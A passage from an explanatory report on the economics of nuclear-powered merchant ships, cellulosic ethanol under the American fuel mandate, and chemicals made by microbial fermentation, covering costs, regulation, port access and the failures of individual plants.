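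When oil became expensive, shipowners found cheaper ways to save fuel than switching to nuclear power. They slowed their ships and replaced steam turbines with diesel engines. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so slowing down by 10 percent cuts power by about 27 percent. Sea-Land, an American container line, bought eight oil-fired ships of 120,000 horsepower each in the early 1970s and sold them to the US Navy a decade later because they burned too much fuel.

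The standard low-sulphur marine fuel averaged $839.50 a ton across 20 large ports in November 2026, according to Ship & Bunker's *LR Approves Rules to Support Nuclear Power Integration in Shipping* (2026). That is about $84 in late-1960s dollars, but a modern diesel burns only about half as much fuel as the steam plant in the calculation, so an owner who switched to nuclear power would save less per mile than in 1974. A carbon price of $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide would increase the saving by adding about $310 to the price of a ton of fuel.

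### Ports that said no

Under the law of the sea, nuclear ships may pass through a country's coastal waters if they carry the right documents and take special precautions, but they have no general right to enter its ports. A power station needs the consent of one country, while a cargo ship needs it from every country where it docks. If each port on an eight-port route independently has a 90 percent chance of admitting the ship, the chance that all eight will admit it is only 43 percent. A ship that can use only certain ports is also hard to sell or move to another trade.

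Mutsu faced opposition even in its home port. Japan loaded the ship's fuel in 1972, but fishermen in northern Honshu kept the ship from leaving because they feared that any contamination would ruin their scallop business. It finally sailed in August 1974 to test the reactor in the open Pacific. On September 1, with the reactor at 1.4 percent of full power, neutrons leaked through a gap in the shielding. Westinghouse had reviewed the design and warned that this could happen. The leak was small, and the crew tried to plug it with boiled rice mixed with boron, which absorbs neutrons.

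Fishing boats then blocked the harbour and kept Mutsu at sea for more than six weeks. The government got the ship home by promising compensation and a different home port. It repaired the shielding, built a new harbour, and completed the reactor's trials in the early 1990s. By the time Mutsu retired in 1992, the programme had cost around 120 billion yen.

Otto Hahn had no such accident. It sailed about 650,000 nautical miles on nuclear power and called at 33 ports in 22 countries, but Germany had to negotiate access country by country. The owners shut down the reactor in 1979 because the ship cost too much to run, and later fitted a diesel engine. Sevmorput entered service less than three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and several Soviet ports on the Pacific at first refused to admit it. It spent years idle before Russia returned it to service in 2016, mainly to supply Arctic projects.

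Cost therefore ended the careers of the two ships that foreign ports did accept, but getting permission to enter those ports added to the cost. The Savannah's shore staff arranged port surveys, standby tugs and entry agreements with foreign governments, which an ordinary cargo ship hardly needs.

### Liability and insurance

Port authorities also want to know who would pay for an accident. Governments tried to settle this in 1962 with the Brussels Convention on the Liability of Operators of Nuclear Ships, which would have made the ship's operator solely liable up to a fixed limit. The convention also covered warships, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept, and it never came into force.

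*Nuclear Propulsion* (2026), a position paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), explains why existing law does not fill the gap. Classification societies set technical standards for ships and inspect them. Maritime law typically makes the shipowner liable up to a limit, with private insurance. Nuclear law makes the reactor's operator liable, with the state paying for damage above a certain level, but its treaties generally exclude reactors on ships. A collision could involve both systems. Even if no radiation escaped, the crew might shut down the reactor and the authorities might close the port.

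The Savannah had no trouble buying ordinary marine insurance. Its premiums came to about $369,000 over four and a half years, while the insurer paid less than $38,000 in claims. MARAD suggested that a nuclear ship might be a better risk than other ships, perhaps because its crew was more careful. But the policy excluded nuclear accidents, for which the US government promised to pay up to $500 million.

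Private insurers still exclude nuclear-powered merchant ships. The International Union of Marine Insurance's *Nuclear Propulsion* (2026) reports that almost all marine policies contain nuclear exclusions because reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, do not want the risk.

Insurers also have little evidence for calculating a premium. The four merchant ships have perhaps 45 years of service between them, without a serious reactor accident. That record rules out only accident rates above about 7 percent per ship per year, at 95 percent confidence. Naval reactors have run for thousands of years in total, but they differ in design and crewing, and navies keep many of the details secret. An insurer could use engineering estimates instead, as it does for power stations on land, but it would still need to know which country's courts would decide claims and what liability limit would apply.

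### Why navies and icebreakers use reactors

A navy avoids most of these problems because one government owns the ship, trains its crew, runs the repair yards and pays for accidents. Warships can do most of their work from home ports. Some countries refuse entry to nuclear-powered warships, as New Zealand has since the 1980s, but a navy can avoid those ports more easily than a shipping line with customers there.

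Range is also worth far more to a navy. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months, while a diesel submarine must regularly take in air to recharge its batteries. A nuclear aircraft carrier can carry more aviation fuel in the space a conventional carrier needs for its own fuel. The advantage was smaller for cruisers. The US Navy built nine nuclear cruisers and had retired them all by 1999, largely because they were expensive to run and refuel.

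Russia's nuclear icebreakers mostly stay in Russian waters and belong to a state company. Breaking thick ice takes enormous power for weeks at a time, far from any fuel depot, so a reactor saves a great deal of oil and many supply trips. The state has also accepted losses that would have ruined a private owner. An accident in 1965 damaged the fuel of the first of these ships, Lenin, and a coolant leak followed two years later. The Soviet government replaced all three reactors with two new ones and kept the ship working until 1989.

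### New rules and new designs

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for nuclear merchant ships in 1981. The code assumes a pressurized-water reactor, and IMO members agreed in June 2025 that it was out of date. They plan to adopt a new version in 2030, along with changes to the main treaty on safety at sea, according to IMO's *Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction (SDC 12), 19-23 January 2026* (2026). The rules would take effect later. The IMO also hopes to adopt a code on crewless ships in 2030 and allows two more years for that code to take effect, but IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations thought even that unrealistic.

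Work on liability is further behind. In April 2026 the IMO's legal committee widened its work on alternative fuels so that it could include nuclear propulsion, but did not discuss nuclear propulsion in substance, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry.

Even with new rules, ports and shipyards would need to make expensive preparations. Port inspectors normally accept a foreign ship's certificates unless something looks wrong, but they have no training or authority to judge a reactor. Most repair yards have no licence for nuclear work, so IACS warns that a damaged ship might have nowhere suitable to go. Ports and yards have little reason to make these large complementary investments before the ships exist.

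Classification societies have moved faster than governments. The American Bureau of Shipping published rules for floating nuclear power plants in 2024, but they do not apply to ships that use reactors for propulsion. In November 2026, the British society Lloyd's Register approved what it believes are the first rules from a classification society to suit every type of ship, according to World Nuclear News' *Lloyd's Register approves new rules for nuclear for maritime* (2026). The rules give designers safety goals without requiring a particular reactor, but they cannot oblige any port to admit a ship.

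| Project | Latest step in 2026 |
|---|---|
| South Korean ship for 15,000 standard containers | Approval in principle, July |
| Hyundai Glovis carrier for 7,000 cars | Approval in principle, June |
| Ship reactor from a consortium led by MIT | Approval in principle, by July |
| American merchant ships promoted by Core Power | Cooperation framework with the US government, August |
| Liquefied gas carrier from Samsung Heavy Industries and partners | Memorandum of understanding, November |

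An approval in principle means that a classification society considers an early concept feasible, but it does not permit anyone to build or operate the ship. Morgan (2026) points out in *Nuclear Ships Just Cleared Three Design Reviews* that none of the three approved projects has a construction contract, a start date for work on the hull, or a country ready to license it. South Korea reportedly spent about $19.5 million developing the container ship's reactor, a small fraction of what NuScale spent on its certification application alone.

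Core Power, a British company, aims for first construction "from 2028", according to World Nuclear News' *Core Power teams up with US Administration on maritime nuclear* (2026). That would be two years before the IMO expects to adopt its new code. No shipowner appears to have placed a firm order for any of these ships.

The gas carrier's developers may have the most realistic plan for gaining access to ports. MarineLink's *MOU Signed to Develop Nuclear-Powered LNG Carrier* (2026) reports that they intend the ship to sail between gas terminals in the United States and Europe. A ship on a fixed route like this might need agreements with only two or three governments and could use the same repair yard throughout its life.

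## Ethanol from plant waste under the American fuel mandate

Microbes can replace petroleum in cars more directly than reactors can, because yeast makes ethanol, which car engines can burn. American distillers were already making billions of gallons of ethanol from corn kernels in 2007, when Congress required refiners to also sell cellulosic biofuel, which comes from non-food plant material such as stalks, grass and wood. The law counts this fuel only if its life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions are at least 60 percent lower than those of petrol or diesel. Nobody was producing it at commercial scale, but Congress scheduled 100 million gallons for 2010 and 16 billion for 2022 (a US gallon is 3.8 litres).

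### From stalks to ethanol

A corn kernel is mostly starch, a chain of glucose molecules that feeds the seedling. A distiller grinds the kernels, cooks them in water, adds enzymes that cut the starch into glucose, and uses yeast to turn the glucose into alcohol. Cellulose is also a chain of glucose, but its chains form tight fibres that hold the plant up and resist decay. Hemicellulose, a mixture of other sugars, surrounds the fibres, and lignin stiffens the whole structure. Cellulose and hemicellulose make up about 60 percent of the plant material and lignin 15 to 25 percent, according to *Fungal-mediated consolidated bioprocessing*.

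The first extra step is pretreatment, which uses heat, often with added chemicals, to open up the fibres. Enzymes cannot reach the cellulose if the treatment is too gentle, but treatment that is too harsh creates compounds that poison the microbes.

Next come the enzymes, called cellulases, which companies obtain from fungi. Lynd, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Cellulosic ethanol*, calculate their cost per gallon as

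C = L × P / Y

L is the number of kilograms of enzyme needed for each tonne of plant material, P is the price per kilogram, and Y is the gallons of ethanol from each tonne. With 10 kilograms at $15 a kilogram and 82.5 gallons a tonne, enzymes cost $1.82 a gallon. Corn distillers pay more per kilogram for their enzymes but need so little that the cost is a few cents a gallon.

Fermentation is also harder. Cellulose yields glucose, a six-carbon sugar, but hemicellulose yields mostly xylose, a five-carbon sugar that ordinary yeast cannot ferment. Companies had to engineer yeast or bacteria to use both sugars. *Simultaneous saccharification and co-fermentation for bioethanol production using corncobs* adds that few microbes can ferment both and tolerate the poisons from pretreatment. Large tanks take longer to fill and mix than laboratory flasks, and because fuel plants are not sterile, other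 microbes can get in and spoil a batch.

### Credits, waivers and landfill gas

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the law, known as the Renewable Fuel Standard, through tradable credits. A producer creates a credit with each gallon of qualifying fuel. Whoever blends the fuel into petrol or diesel can separate the credit and sell it. Refiners and importers must hand in enough credits each year to match their share of the national requirement, so a refiner that blends no biofuel can comply by buying spare credits from another.

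Congress anticipated that production might fall short. If EPA forecasts less cellulosic fuel than the law requires, it must lower the requirement to its forecast and sell waiver credits to refiners, as S&P Global explains. EPA had to do so every year from 2010 to 2022. The first two columns of figures below, in millions of gallons, come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026).

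| Year | Congress's schedule | EPA's final requirement | Cellulosic fuel made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | None |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.5, later struck down | 0.02 of ethanol |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | No ethanol, but a little petrol and diesel from wood |
| 2015 | 3,000 | 123 | 2.2 of ethanol, and much more gas |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | Almost entirely gas |
| 2026 | None | 1,360 | Mostly gas |

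According to Scientific American's *Whatever Happened to Advanced Biofuels?*, the 2012 ethanol was a single batch from Blue Sugars, a South Dakota company that then went out of business.

The gas is methane, which microbes release as they break down buried rubbish, sewage and manure. In 2014 EPA began counting it as cellulosic fuel when trucks and buses burn it, and requirements rose steeply after that. This gas has supplied roughly 90% or more of cellulosic credits in recent years. Most of the rest comes from ethanol that distillers make from the fibre in corn kernels, a simpler process than using stalks. Many of the trucks would otherwise have burned fossil natural gas, so a cellulosic credit no longer means anyone has used less petroleum.

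Even with gas included, EPA has recently overestimated supply. In March 2024 it refused to lower the 2023 requirement (EPA, *Denial of AFPM Petition for Partial Waiver of 2023 Cellulosic Biofuel Standard*, 2024), but it later lowered the requirements for 2024 and 2025. The latest rule, EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), made the 2025 cut and set volumes for 2026 and 2027. Gas producers have sued over the cut because it reduces demand for their credits, and several refiners are challenging the whole rule.

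### The 2013 ruling on optimistic forecasts

EPA forecast 5 million gallons of cellulosic fuel for 2010 and 6.6 million for 2011. Producers made none in either year. When EPA raised its forecast to 8.7 million for 2012, the oil industry sued.

EPA had admitted that it wanted its number to promote growth in the industry. In January 2013 a federal appeals court ruled this illegal. Judge Williams (2013), in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that Congress had asked for a prediction of what would actually happen, and that EPA could not deliberately make overestimates more likely than underestimates. EPA could still use producers' own estimates if it treated them cautiously. The court also let EPA keep the larger requirement for advanced biofuels, because refiners could meet it with Brazilian sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel.

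Courts had upheld other rules that required technology not yet invented, such as cleaner diesel engines, but those rules put pressure on the companies that would have to invent it. Williams described EPA as telling cellulosic producers to do a good job and adding, "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Those customers were the refiners, who could do little to help a cellulosic plant work.

That criticism of the forecasts is fair, but it understates what a mandate can do. A guaranteed buyer makes it easier for a producer to borrow, even if the buyer knows nothing about the technology. After the ruling, refiners still had to buy whatever producers could realistically make, and several large plants were already under construction.

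### Five plants

The first two companies in the table used heat and catalysts. Range Fuels turned wood chips into gas and tried to make alcohol from it. KiOR made a crude oil from wood and refined it into petrol and diesel. The other three plants used enzymes and fermentation to make ethanol from straw or from corn stalks, leaves and cobs, known as stover.

| Plant | Construction cost | Planned output, million gallons a year | What happened |
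|---|---|---|---|
| Range Fuels, Georgia | Federal support of up to $156 million, plus private money | 100 eventually | Made some methanol and very little ethanol, closed in 2011 |
| KiOR, Mississippi | More than $200 million | 13 | Made less than 1 million gallons in 2013, went bankrupt in 2014 |
| Abengoa, Kansas | $445 million | 25 | Opened in October 2014, idle by 2016 |
| DuPont, Iowa | $500 million, including equipment to collect stover | 30 | Opened in October 2015, put up for sale in 2017 |
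| POET-DSM, Iowa | $275 million | 20 | Opened in September 2014, ended commercial production in 2019 |

The costs of the last three come from Lynd and colleagues. Other published figures for Abengoa's plant range from $300 million (*Beyond the corn*, Star Tribune) to $500 million (Gies).

At the beginning of 2015, four American companies said they were producing cellulosic ethanol, and their plants had a combined capacity of 60 million gallons a year. They made 2.2 million gallons that year, or 3.6 percent of capacity, according to Advanced Biofuels USA's *Cellulosic Ethanol Falls A Few Billion Gallons Short*. Before the court case, the government's energy statisticians, who were the cautious forecasters, had assumed that a new commercial plant would reach 25 percent of capacity in its first year.

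DuPont's plant never got beyond start-up. A DuPont spokeswoman said the company had run the process only "up to and including fermentation", according to Advanced Biofuels USA's *Nevada DowDuPont Plant*.

POET-DSM, a joint venture of an American ethanol company and a Dutch biotechnology firm, came closest to success. One review, *Enzymatic processing of lignocellulosic biomass*, says that its plant ran 80 percent of the time in 2017 and for a while made about 80 million litres a year. The figure for running time is more believable than the one for output, because 80 million litres is roughly the plant's full capacity, and a company spokesman said late in 2017 that the plant had not reached that level.

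### What broke

Most of the trouble came in preparing the stover for the biochemical process. Farmers bale stover from the ground after the harvest, so it arrives with soil, rocks and bits of metal, and its moisture varies from bale to bale. At the POET-DSM plant, machines cut the twine, shredded the bales and shook out the debris. The stalks were so abrasive that, as the plant's manager put it, "you just have to throw more steel and power at it". In WILL's *Cellulosic Ethanol Push Stalls In The Midwest Amid Financial, Technical Challenges*, the manager said the biochemical process itself had been "solid" in the laboratory, the pilot plant and the factory.

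Corn kernels pour almost like a liquid. Shredded stalks are light, springy and irregular, so they form arches inside hoppers and jam feeders, according to *Machine Learning Assisted Cross-Scale Hopper Design for Flowing Biomass Granular Materials*. A jam at the front of the plant soon stops every later step. A plant with four steps in a row, each running 80 percent of the time, would run only 41 percent of the time if breakdowns were independent and there were no storage between steps.

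Even collecting the stover was difficult. In Physics Today's *Whatever happened to cellulosic ethanol?* (2022), the chemical engineer Bruce Dale says that hauling stover more than about 80 kilometres is uneconomic and that storage sites regularly caught fire. The POET-DSM plant needed 770 tons a day, but farmers were taking no more than a fifth of the stover from each field to protect the soil. No company had bought stover on that scale before, so each plant had to create its own supply chain.

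### Oil prices and policy doubt

Oil fell from more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $50 by early 2015, just as the three midwestern fermentation plants were starting up. This hurt every maker of alternative fuels. But cellulosic producers had an unusual form of protection, because the law ties the price of a waiver credit to the price of petrol:

waiver credit = $3.00 − wholesale price of a gallon of petrol, with a minimum of $0.25

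Both dollar amounts rise with inflation. A refiner can meet its cellulosic obligation with either a cellulosic credit or a waiver credit plus an ordinary advanced-biofuel credit, so the prices of the two options tend to move together. As petrol got cheaper, the price of a waiver credit rose from $0.64 in 2015 to $2.00 in 2017. A plant that worked properly would therefore have recovered, through its credits, much of what it lost on the fuel itself.

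But investors could not be sure the credits would last. EPA should have set the 2014 requirement by November 2013 but did not publish it until November 2015, eleven months after the year ended. Members of Congress repeatedly tried to repeal or change the law. POET-DSM blamed unstable policy when it stopped production, although it had received about $120 million in state and federal incentives, according to Farm Progress. Abengoa had financial problems unrelated to its Kansas plant, and DuPont lost interest in ethanol after merging with Dow.

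Uncertainty about policy probably explains why nobody built a second round of plants. It does not explain the first round's failures well, because the owners of those plants already had funding and still could not make much fuel. Gas producers also expanded under the same late and disputed rules, although their task was easier because landfills already produce methane and a company mainly needs pipes and cleaning equipment to sell it.

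### Modelled and achieved costs

In 2012 government researchers reported that their pilot plant could make ethanol at a modelled commercial cost of $2.15 a gallon, down from about $9 a decade earlier, according to AltEnergyStocks' *Earth to Cellulosic Ethanol*. The estimate was for a mature plant whose builders had already learned from earlier ones, and was based on a construction cost of about $7 for each gallon of yearly capacity.

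The six first-of-a-kind plants that Lynd and colleagues examined in the United States, Brazil and Italy cost an average of $13.81 per gallon of yearly capacity to build, compared with about $2 for a corn ethanol plant. No company has published full production costs, but the group's figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate in the table uses a price of $70 a tonne for plant material and half the earlier figure for enzymes. It leaves out labour, upkeep and income from by-products such as electricity.

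| Cost per gallon | Investors require 8% | Investors require about 16% |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $1.41 | $2.76 |
| Plant material | $0.85 | $0.85 |
| Enzymes | $0.91 | $0.91 |
| Total at full output | $3.17 | $4.52 |
| Total at half output | $4.58 | $7.28 |

Ethanol sold for about $2.68 a gallon when oil cost $100 a barrel and $1.57 when oil cost $30. On these figures, cellulosic ethanol could not compete at either oil price without credits. With credits, a gallon might have brought in at least $4 in 2017, about $1.50 of it from the fuel itself. At that price, a plant running at full output could have earned its owners a return of roughly 13 percent before labour and upkeep. At half output, the return would have been less than 8 percent before those costs, so reliable machinery mattered more to these plants than the price of oil.

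Even full output might not have attracted many new investors, because labour and maintenance would have lowered the return, and investors usually want a high return from a risky process. Later targets have also depended on favourable assumptions. To get the fuel down to $2.50 for the energy in a gallon of petrol by 2030, the government's modellers had to assume that plant material could be delivered to the reactor for less than $71.30 a ton. According to *Total and Sustainable Utilization of Biomass Resources*, this would be very difficult with current technology, given the experience of the first plants.

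Costs might well have fallen with practice, as they did for ethanol from corn and sugarcane. But reaching 16 billion gallons would have taken 640 plants the size of Abengoa's. Building all 640 at the average construction cost of the first six plants would have taken about $220 billion.

### Corn ethanol and the blend wall

Corn ethanol shows that the mandate itself could work. American production rose from about 6.5 billion gallons in 2007 to more than 13 billion in 2010 and 16.5 billion in 2025. Refiners used the same system of credits for corn ethanol and ethanol from plant waste, but corn distillers had a proven process, distilleries that were cheap to build, and a crop that farmers already harvested, stored and shipped. Tax credits and state bans on a rival petrol additive also helped them. About 40 percent of the American corn crop now goes to ethanol production.

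The law allows at most 15 billion gallons of corn ethanol a year to count towards the mandate. Carmakers designed most American cars for petrol with no more than 10 percent ethanol, which creates a second, practical limit known as the blend wall. Americans buy roughly 137 billion gallons of petrol a year, so ordinary blends can absorb about 14 billion gallons of ethanol. Corn distillers already make more than that and export much of the surplus.

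Cellulosic ethanol would therefore have had trouble finding buyers even if the plants had worked. Congress's 16 billion gallons, added to 15 billion from corn, would have come to more than a fifth of all petrol. Some producers could have made drop-in petrol or diesel instead, as KiOR tried, but the three big fermentation plants all made ethanol. The House of Representatives passed a bill in May 2026 to allow year-round sales of petrol with 15 percent ethanol. Even if every driver used that blend, it would use only about 21 billion gallons of ethanol, and electric cars are reducing demand for petrol.

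Corn ethanol has replaced a useful but modest amount of petroleum. A gallon of ethanol contains about two-thirds as much energy as a gallon of petrol, so the 2025 output, including exports, was equivalent to roughly 0.7 million barrels of petrol a day. The United States uses about 20 million barrels of oil a day.

### Raízen's plants in Brazil

Raízen, a joint venture of Shell and the Brazilian company Cosan, avoided the worst problem of the Iowa plants. Sugar mills crush whole cane stalks for their juice, which leaves a fibrous pulp called bagasse already at the mill, so nobody has to bale it from a field. Raízen opened a cellulosic plant beside its mill at Piracicaba in 2014. The plant cost $102 million, or $9.62 per gallon of yearly capacity, the lowest per-gallon cost of the six plants that Lynd and colleagues compared.

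The plant had difficulties at first, but a Raízen executive said in 2022 that it had met its production targets for three years. It exported all its cellulosic ethanol to the United States and Europe, where incentives raised the price. Raízen planned to have 20 such plants by 2030. Lynd, who had co-founded a failed American cellulosic company, pointed out that a process that worked at one Brazilian mill could move to a hundred others, while each new American plant had to arrange its own supply.

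GranBio, another Brazilian company, had access to bagasse but still stopped making cellulosic ethanol at its $265 million plant. Raízen itself lost $1.45 billion in one quarter (Mann, 2026, *Raízen's Loss Balloons to $1.45 Billion as Brazil's Biggest Debt Deal Nears*). In July 2026 a São Paulo court approved the company's plan to restructure about 61.4 billion reais (US$10.9 billion) of debt. Shareholders have since agreed to separate its fuel distribution business from its sugar and ethanol business (Folha de S.Paulo, 2026, *Raízen considera vender negócio de distribuição de combustíveis, diz Ometto*).

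On December 3, 2026, Raízen said it would make cellulosic ethanol at only one plant, Univalem, in the state of São Paulo. InfoMoney's *Raízen passará a concentrar produção de E2G na unidade Univalem* (2026) reports that the company cited its restructuring and market conditions. A company with that much debt might close even plants that cover their running costs if they need more investment. Still, Raízen chose to keep one cellulosic plant, not 20, even though it had better access to cheap plant material than any American producer.

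### Was the technology ready?

Factories have made ethanol from wood for more than a century. A Swedish pulp mill began around 1909, and the Norwegian company Borregaard has done it commercially for decades, according to *Deep Eutectic Solvents for Pretreatment of Lignocellulose Biomass*. These mills treat wood with acid to make pulp, which leaves a liquid full of sugar. Extracting that sugar is the hardest step in making ethanol, and the mills do it at almost no extra cost, but the amount of ethanol they can make is limited by how much pulp they produce.

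No similar evidence existed for stover in 2007. Advanced Biofuels USA's *The Grand Challenge of Cellulosic Biofuels* argues that governments and investors wrongly assumed the technology was finished and needed only money to spread. They paid for large, separate factories when smaller units attached to existing mills would have been a safer way to learn. Lynd recalls telling investors that his company's process was "not that different and not that good", and being told that it just had to be first.

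The Abengoa and DuPont plants never showed that the process worked at commercial scale, even ignoring cost, so it was not technically ready. POET-DSM's plant came close by 2017. Raízen's production record suggests that the technology was ready at Brazilian sugar mills by about 2020, but at a price that depended on foreign incentives. China now has the largest estimated operating capacity, according to IEA Bioenergy's *Tracking cellulosic ethanol* (2026), but capacity is weak evidence of output, as the American plants showed in 2015.

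## Chemicals and plastics made by microbes

Makers of cellulosic ethanol struggled to get sugar out of stalks, and then had to sell a cheap fuel. A chemical company can buy corn or cane sugar instead, because many chemicals sell for several times the price of fuel. Even so, microbial production has lost some chemical markets while winning others. Fermentation supplied two-thirds of American butanol and a tenth of American acetone in 1945, according to *Butanol production from lignocellulosic biomass*. Petrochemical plants had taken most of this business by the early 1960s.

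### Weizmann's bacterium

In the First World War, Britain needed acetone to make cordite, the propellant in its shells. Before the war, nearly all acetone came from heating wood. Chaim Weizmann, a chemist in Manchester, had been looking for a way to make synthetic rubber and had found a bacterium, now named *Clostridium acetobutylicum*, that turns the starch in maize into butanol, acetone and a little ethanol.

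The Admiralty backed Weizmann in 1915, and pilot trials at a London distillery turned 100 tons of grain into 12 tons of acetone, according to *Solvent-Producing Clostridia Revisited* (Jones, Schulz and colleagues, 2023). By the end of the war the process had also run in Canada, India and the United States. The Toronto plant was the most reliable, losing only 24 of its 3,958 batches.

The bacterium makes about twice as much butanol as acetone, and at first nobody wanted the butanol. Two converted distilleries in Terre Haute, Indiana, made 1,300 tons of it in 1918 and put most of it in a storage tank. Then the growing American car industry needed a faster-drying lacquer, and butanol was an ideal solvent for it. The Commercial Solvents Corporation, which had bought the Terre Haute plant and an exclusive licence to the process, produced 40,000 tons of solvents in 1928. Competitors entered the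 market when the patent on the process expired, and acetone-butanol became the world's second-largest industrial fermentation after ethanol.

### How petrochemicals took the market

Petrochemical companies make butanol and acetone from propylene, a gas that refineries and steam crackers produce in large quantities. Many also get acetone as a by-product of making phenol, so they can sell it cheaply.

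Fermentation companies' costs were also rising. In the early 1930s they had switched from maize to molasses, the syrup left over from sugar refining, because there was a glut. After the Second World War molasses became much more expensive. *Reviving the Weizmann process for commercial n-butanol production* attributes the decline to the higher cost of raw material and to the process's poor yield, slow speed and dilute output.

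A wartime plant at Melle in France got 23 to 24 kilograms of solvent from 100 kilograms of maize, but its mash was only 8 to 9 percent maize, so the finished liquid contained about 2 percent solvent. Distillers had to heat all the water to recover the solvent. A richer mash would have helped little, because butanol poisons the bacteria that make it.

The factories also could not run continuously, unlike petrochemical plants. *Chromosomal integration of the pSOL1 megaplasmid of Clostridium acetobutylicum* explains that over many generations the bacteria stop making solvents because they lose a large loop of DNA that carries the necessary genes. Operators therefore had to keep starting new batches from fresh cultures. Viruses also attacked the bacteria. *Bacteriophage Challenges in Industrial Processes* reports that an infection at Commercial Solvents in the early 1920s halved yields for about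 a year. The company responded by adding 12 tanks and building a second plant.

Fermentation was the established technology in this case, and its owners had already paid for their factories. That usually protects an old technology, but it did not help here because the plants had to keep buying molasses. Even so, Publicker, a Philadelphia distiller, made solvents by fermentation until 1977, and state-run factories in the Soviet Union and China kept going for strategic reasons.

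### Concentration, speed and yield

Konzock and Nielsen (2024), in *TRYing to evaluate production costs in microbial biotechnology*, judge a fermentation by its titre, rate and yield. Each mainly affects a different cost, as *What drives the cost of biowaste-to-lipase production?* explains.

The concentration of product at the end of a batch, measured in grams per litre, largely determines the cost of recovering the product. At 20 grams per litre, roughly what the old butanol plants achieved, a factory must process 50 litres for each kilogram of product. The bacteria that DuPont uses to make propanediol have reached 135 grams per litre, which cuts this to about 7 litres.

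Speed is the number of grams that each litre of tank produces in an hour, and it determines how much tank a factory needs:

tank volume = yearly output / (speed × hours of operation)

A butanol batch that made 20 grams a litre in 48 hours averaged 0.42 grams a litre per hour. At that rate, a factory making 50,000 tonnes in 8,000 hours would need 15 million litres of tanks, even with no time allowed for cleaning. At propanediol's rate of 3.5 grams a litre per hour, it would need 1.8 million litres.

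Yield is the weight of product made from each kilogram of sugar. It matters most for cheap products, because sugar makes up a larger share of their cost.

*A unifying equation for fermentation sustainability across the titer-rate-yield landscape* reports how these measures combine. Its researchers simulated 32 kinds of factory, each with 7,500 combinations of the three measures. At a constant speed, one equation fitted the lowest price at which each factory could sell its product almost perfectly:

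price = a + b/Y + c/T + d/(Y × T)

Y is yield, T is concentration, and the other four numbers depend on the factory. Because Y and T are in the denominators, early improvements help far more than later ones. Raising T from 10 to 20 grams a litre saves 50 litres of processing for each kilogram of product, but raising it from 100 to 200 saves only 5. The equation describes simulated factories that work as designed, so it leaves out infections and breakdowns.

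### The sugar cost floor

A factory can never make a product for less than the cost of the sugar that goes into it:

cost floor = price of sugar / yield

The table uses 35 cents a kilogram for sugar, roughly the world price of raw sugar in 2025. The yields are the most that chemistry or the microbe's usual pathway allows, and real factories get less. The petroleum prices are rough figures for normal times, not for 2026, when war disrupted supplies.

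| Product | Highest yield, kg per kg of sugar | Sugar cost per kg of product | Petroleum rival, price per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene, by way of ethanol | 0.31 | $1.13 | Ethylene, $0.80 |
| Farnesene, as a fuel | 0.32 | $1.09 | Diesel, $0.70 |
| Butanol | 0.41 | $0.85 | Butanol, $1.10 |
| PHB, the simplest polyhydroxyalkanoate | 0.48 | $0.73 | Polyethylene, $1.00 |
| Propanediol | 0.63 | $0.56 | Propanediol, $2.00 |
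| Polylactic acid | 0.80 | $0.44 | Polystyrene, $1.20 |
| Succinic acid | 1.12 | $0.31 | Succinic acid, $2.50 |

The differences come mostly from oxygen. Sugar is 53 percent oxygen by weight, while ethylene and farnesene contain none, so a microbe making them has to discard more than half of the sugar it eats. Succinic acid is more than half oxygen, and its yield can exceed 1 because the microbe also takes in carbon dioxide. Petroleum contains almost no oxygen, so a chemical plant has to add some to make an acid or an alcohol.

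At these prices, no improvement in the microbe could make ethylene or diesel fuel profitable without a premium or subsidy. The Brazilian company Braskem has made polyethylene from cane ethanol since 2010, but it sells the plastic to customers who will pay extra. After buying the sugar, a producer of butanol or PHB would have only about 25 cents a kilogram left to cover all other costs.

Microbes have better prospects with products that are already expensive. *Microbial Pathways for Cost-Effective Low-Carbon Renewable Indigoidine* calculates that one bacterium could make a blue dye for $2.90 a kilogram, against $5.70 for synthetic indigo. The comparison assumes that a kilogram of either dye colours equally well, and at present yields, dye from the other microbes in the study would cost up to six times the price of indigo. The market for blue dye is also tiny compared with the market for plastics.

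### Tanks and scale-up

The factory can easily cost more than the sugar. *Sustainable Triacetic Acid Lactone Production from Sugarcane by Fermentation and Crystallization* models the production of a possible raw material for other chemicals. Even with a yield close to the theoretical limit and a concentration of 100 grams per litre, the lowest possible price was $2.11 a kilogram. Sugar at 35 cents a kilogram would account for well under half of that price.

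A precommercial plant, which tests a process before a company builds the full factory, can cost $100 million to $200 million to build. A commercial plant can cost up to $2 billion and take two to five years to build and prepare. These typical costs come from *Scale U.S. Innovations*, by the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created.

The Canadian-American company BioAmber spent about $141 million on a plant that could make 30,000 tonnes of succinic acid a year. Repaying that over 20 years at an 8 percent return adds 48 cents to the cost of each kilogram if the plant runs at full capacity. At the 16 percent return that investors might want from a new process, it adds 80 cents, or $1.59 if the plant runs at half capacity.

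Large tanks also behave differently from laboratory flasks. A tank with 1,000 times the volume of a flask and the same shape has only 100 times the wall area, so each litre has a tenth as much cooling surface. Microbes that need oxygen are harder to supply in a deep tank, and microbes near the sugar inlet may get too much food while others starve. As a result, a strain that did well in the laboratory may grow slowly or make the wrong product.

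Contamination is another risk. *The Economics of Acetone Butanol Fermentation Theoretical and Market Considerations* notes that a sterile plant unavoidably costs more than an ethanol distillery, and that saving money on equipment can be catastrophic. It ranks financing as the largest cost after raw material and energy.

### Six products

*Translating advances in microbial bioproduction to sustainable biotechnology* (2022) points out that a drop-in product succeeds only if it can compete with its petrochemical equivalent. The alternative is what researchers at the German consultancy nova-Institute call a "dedicated" product, which has properties that no petrochemical offers. It has no identical rival, but the seller has to persuade customers to change their own products or machines.

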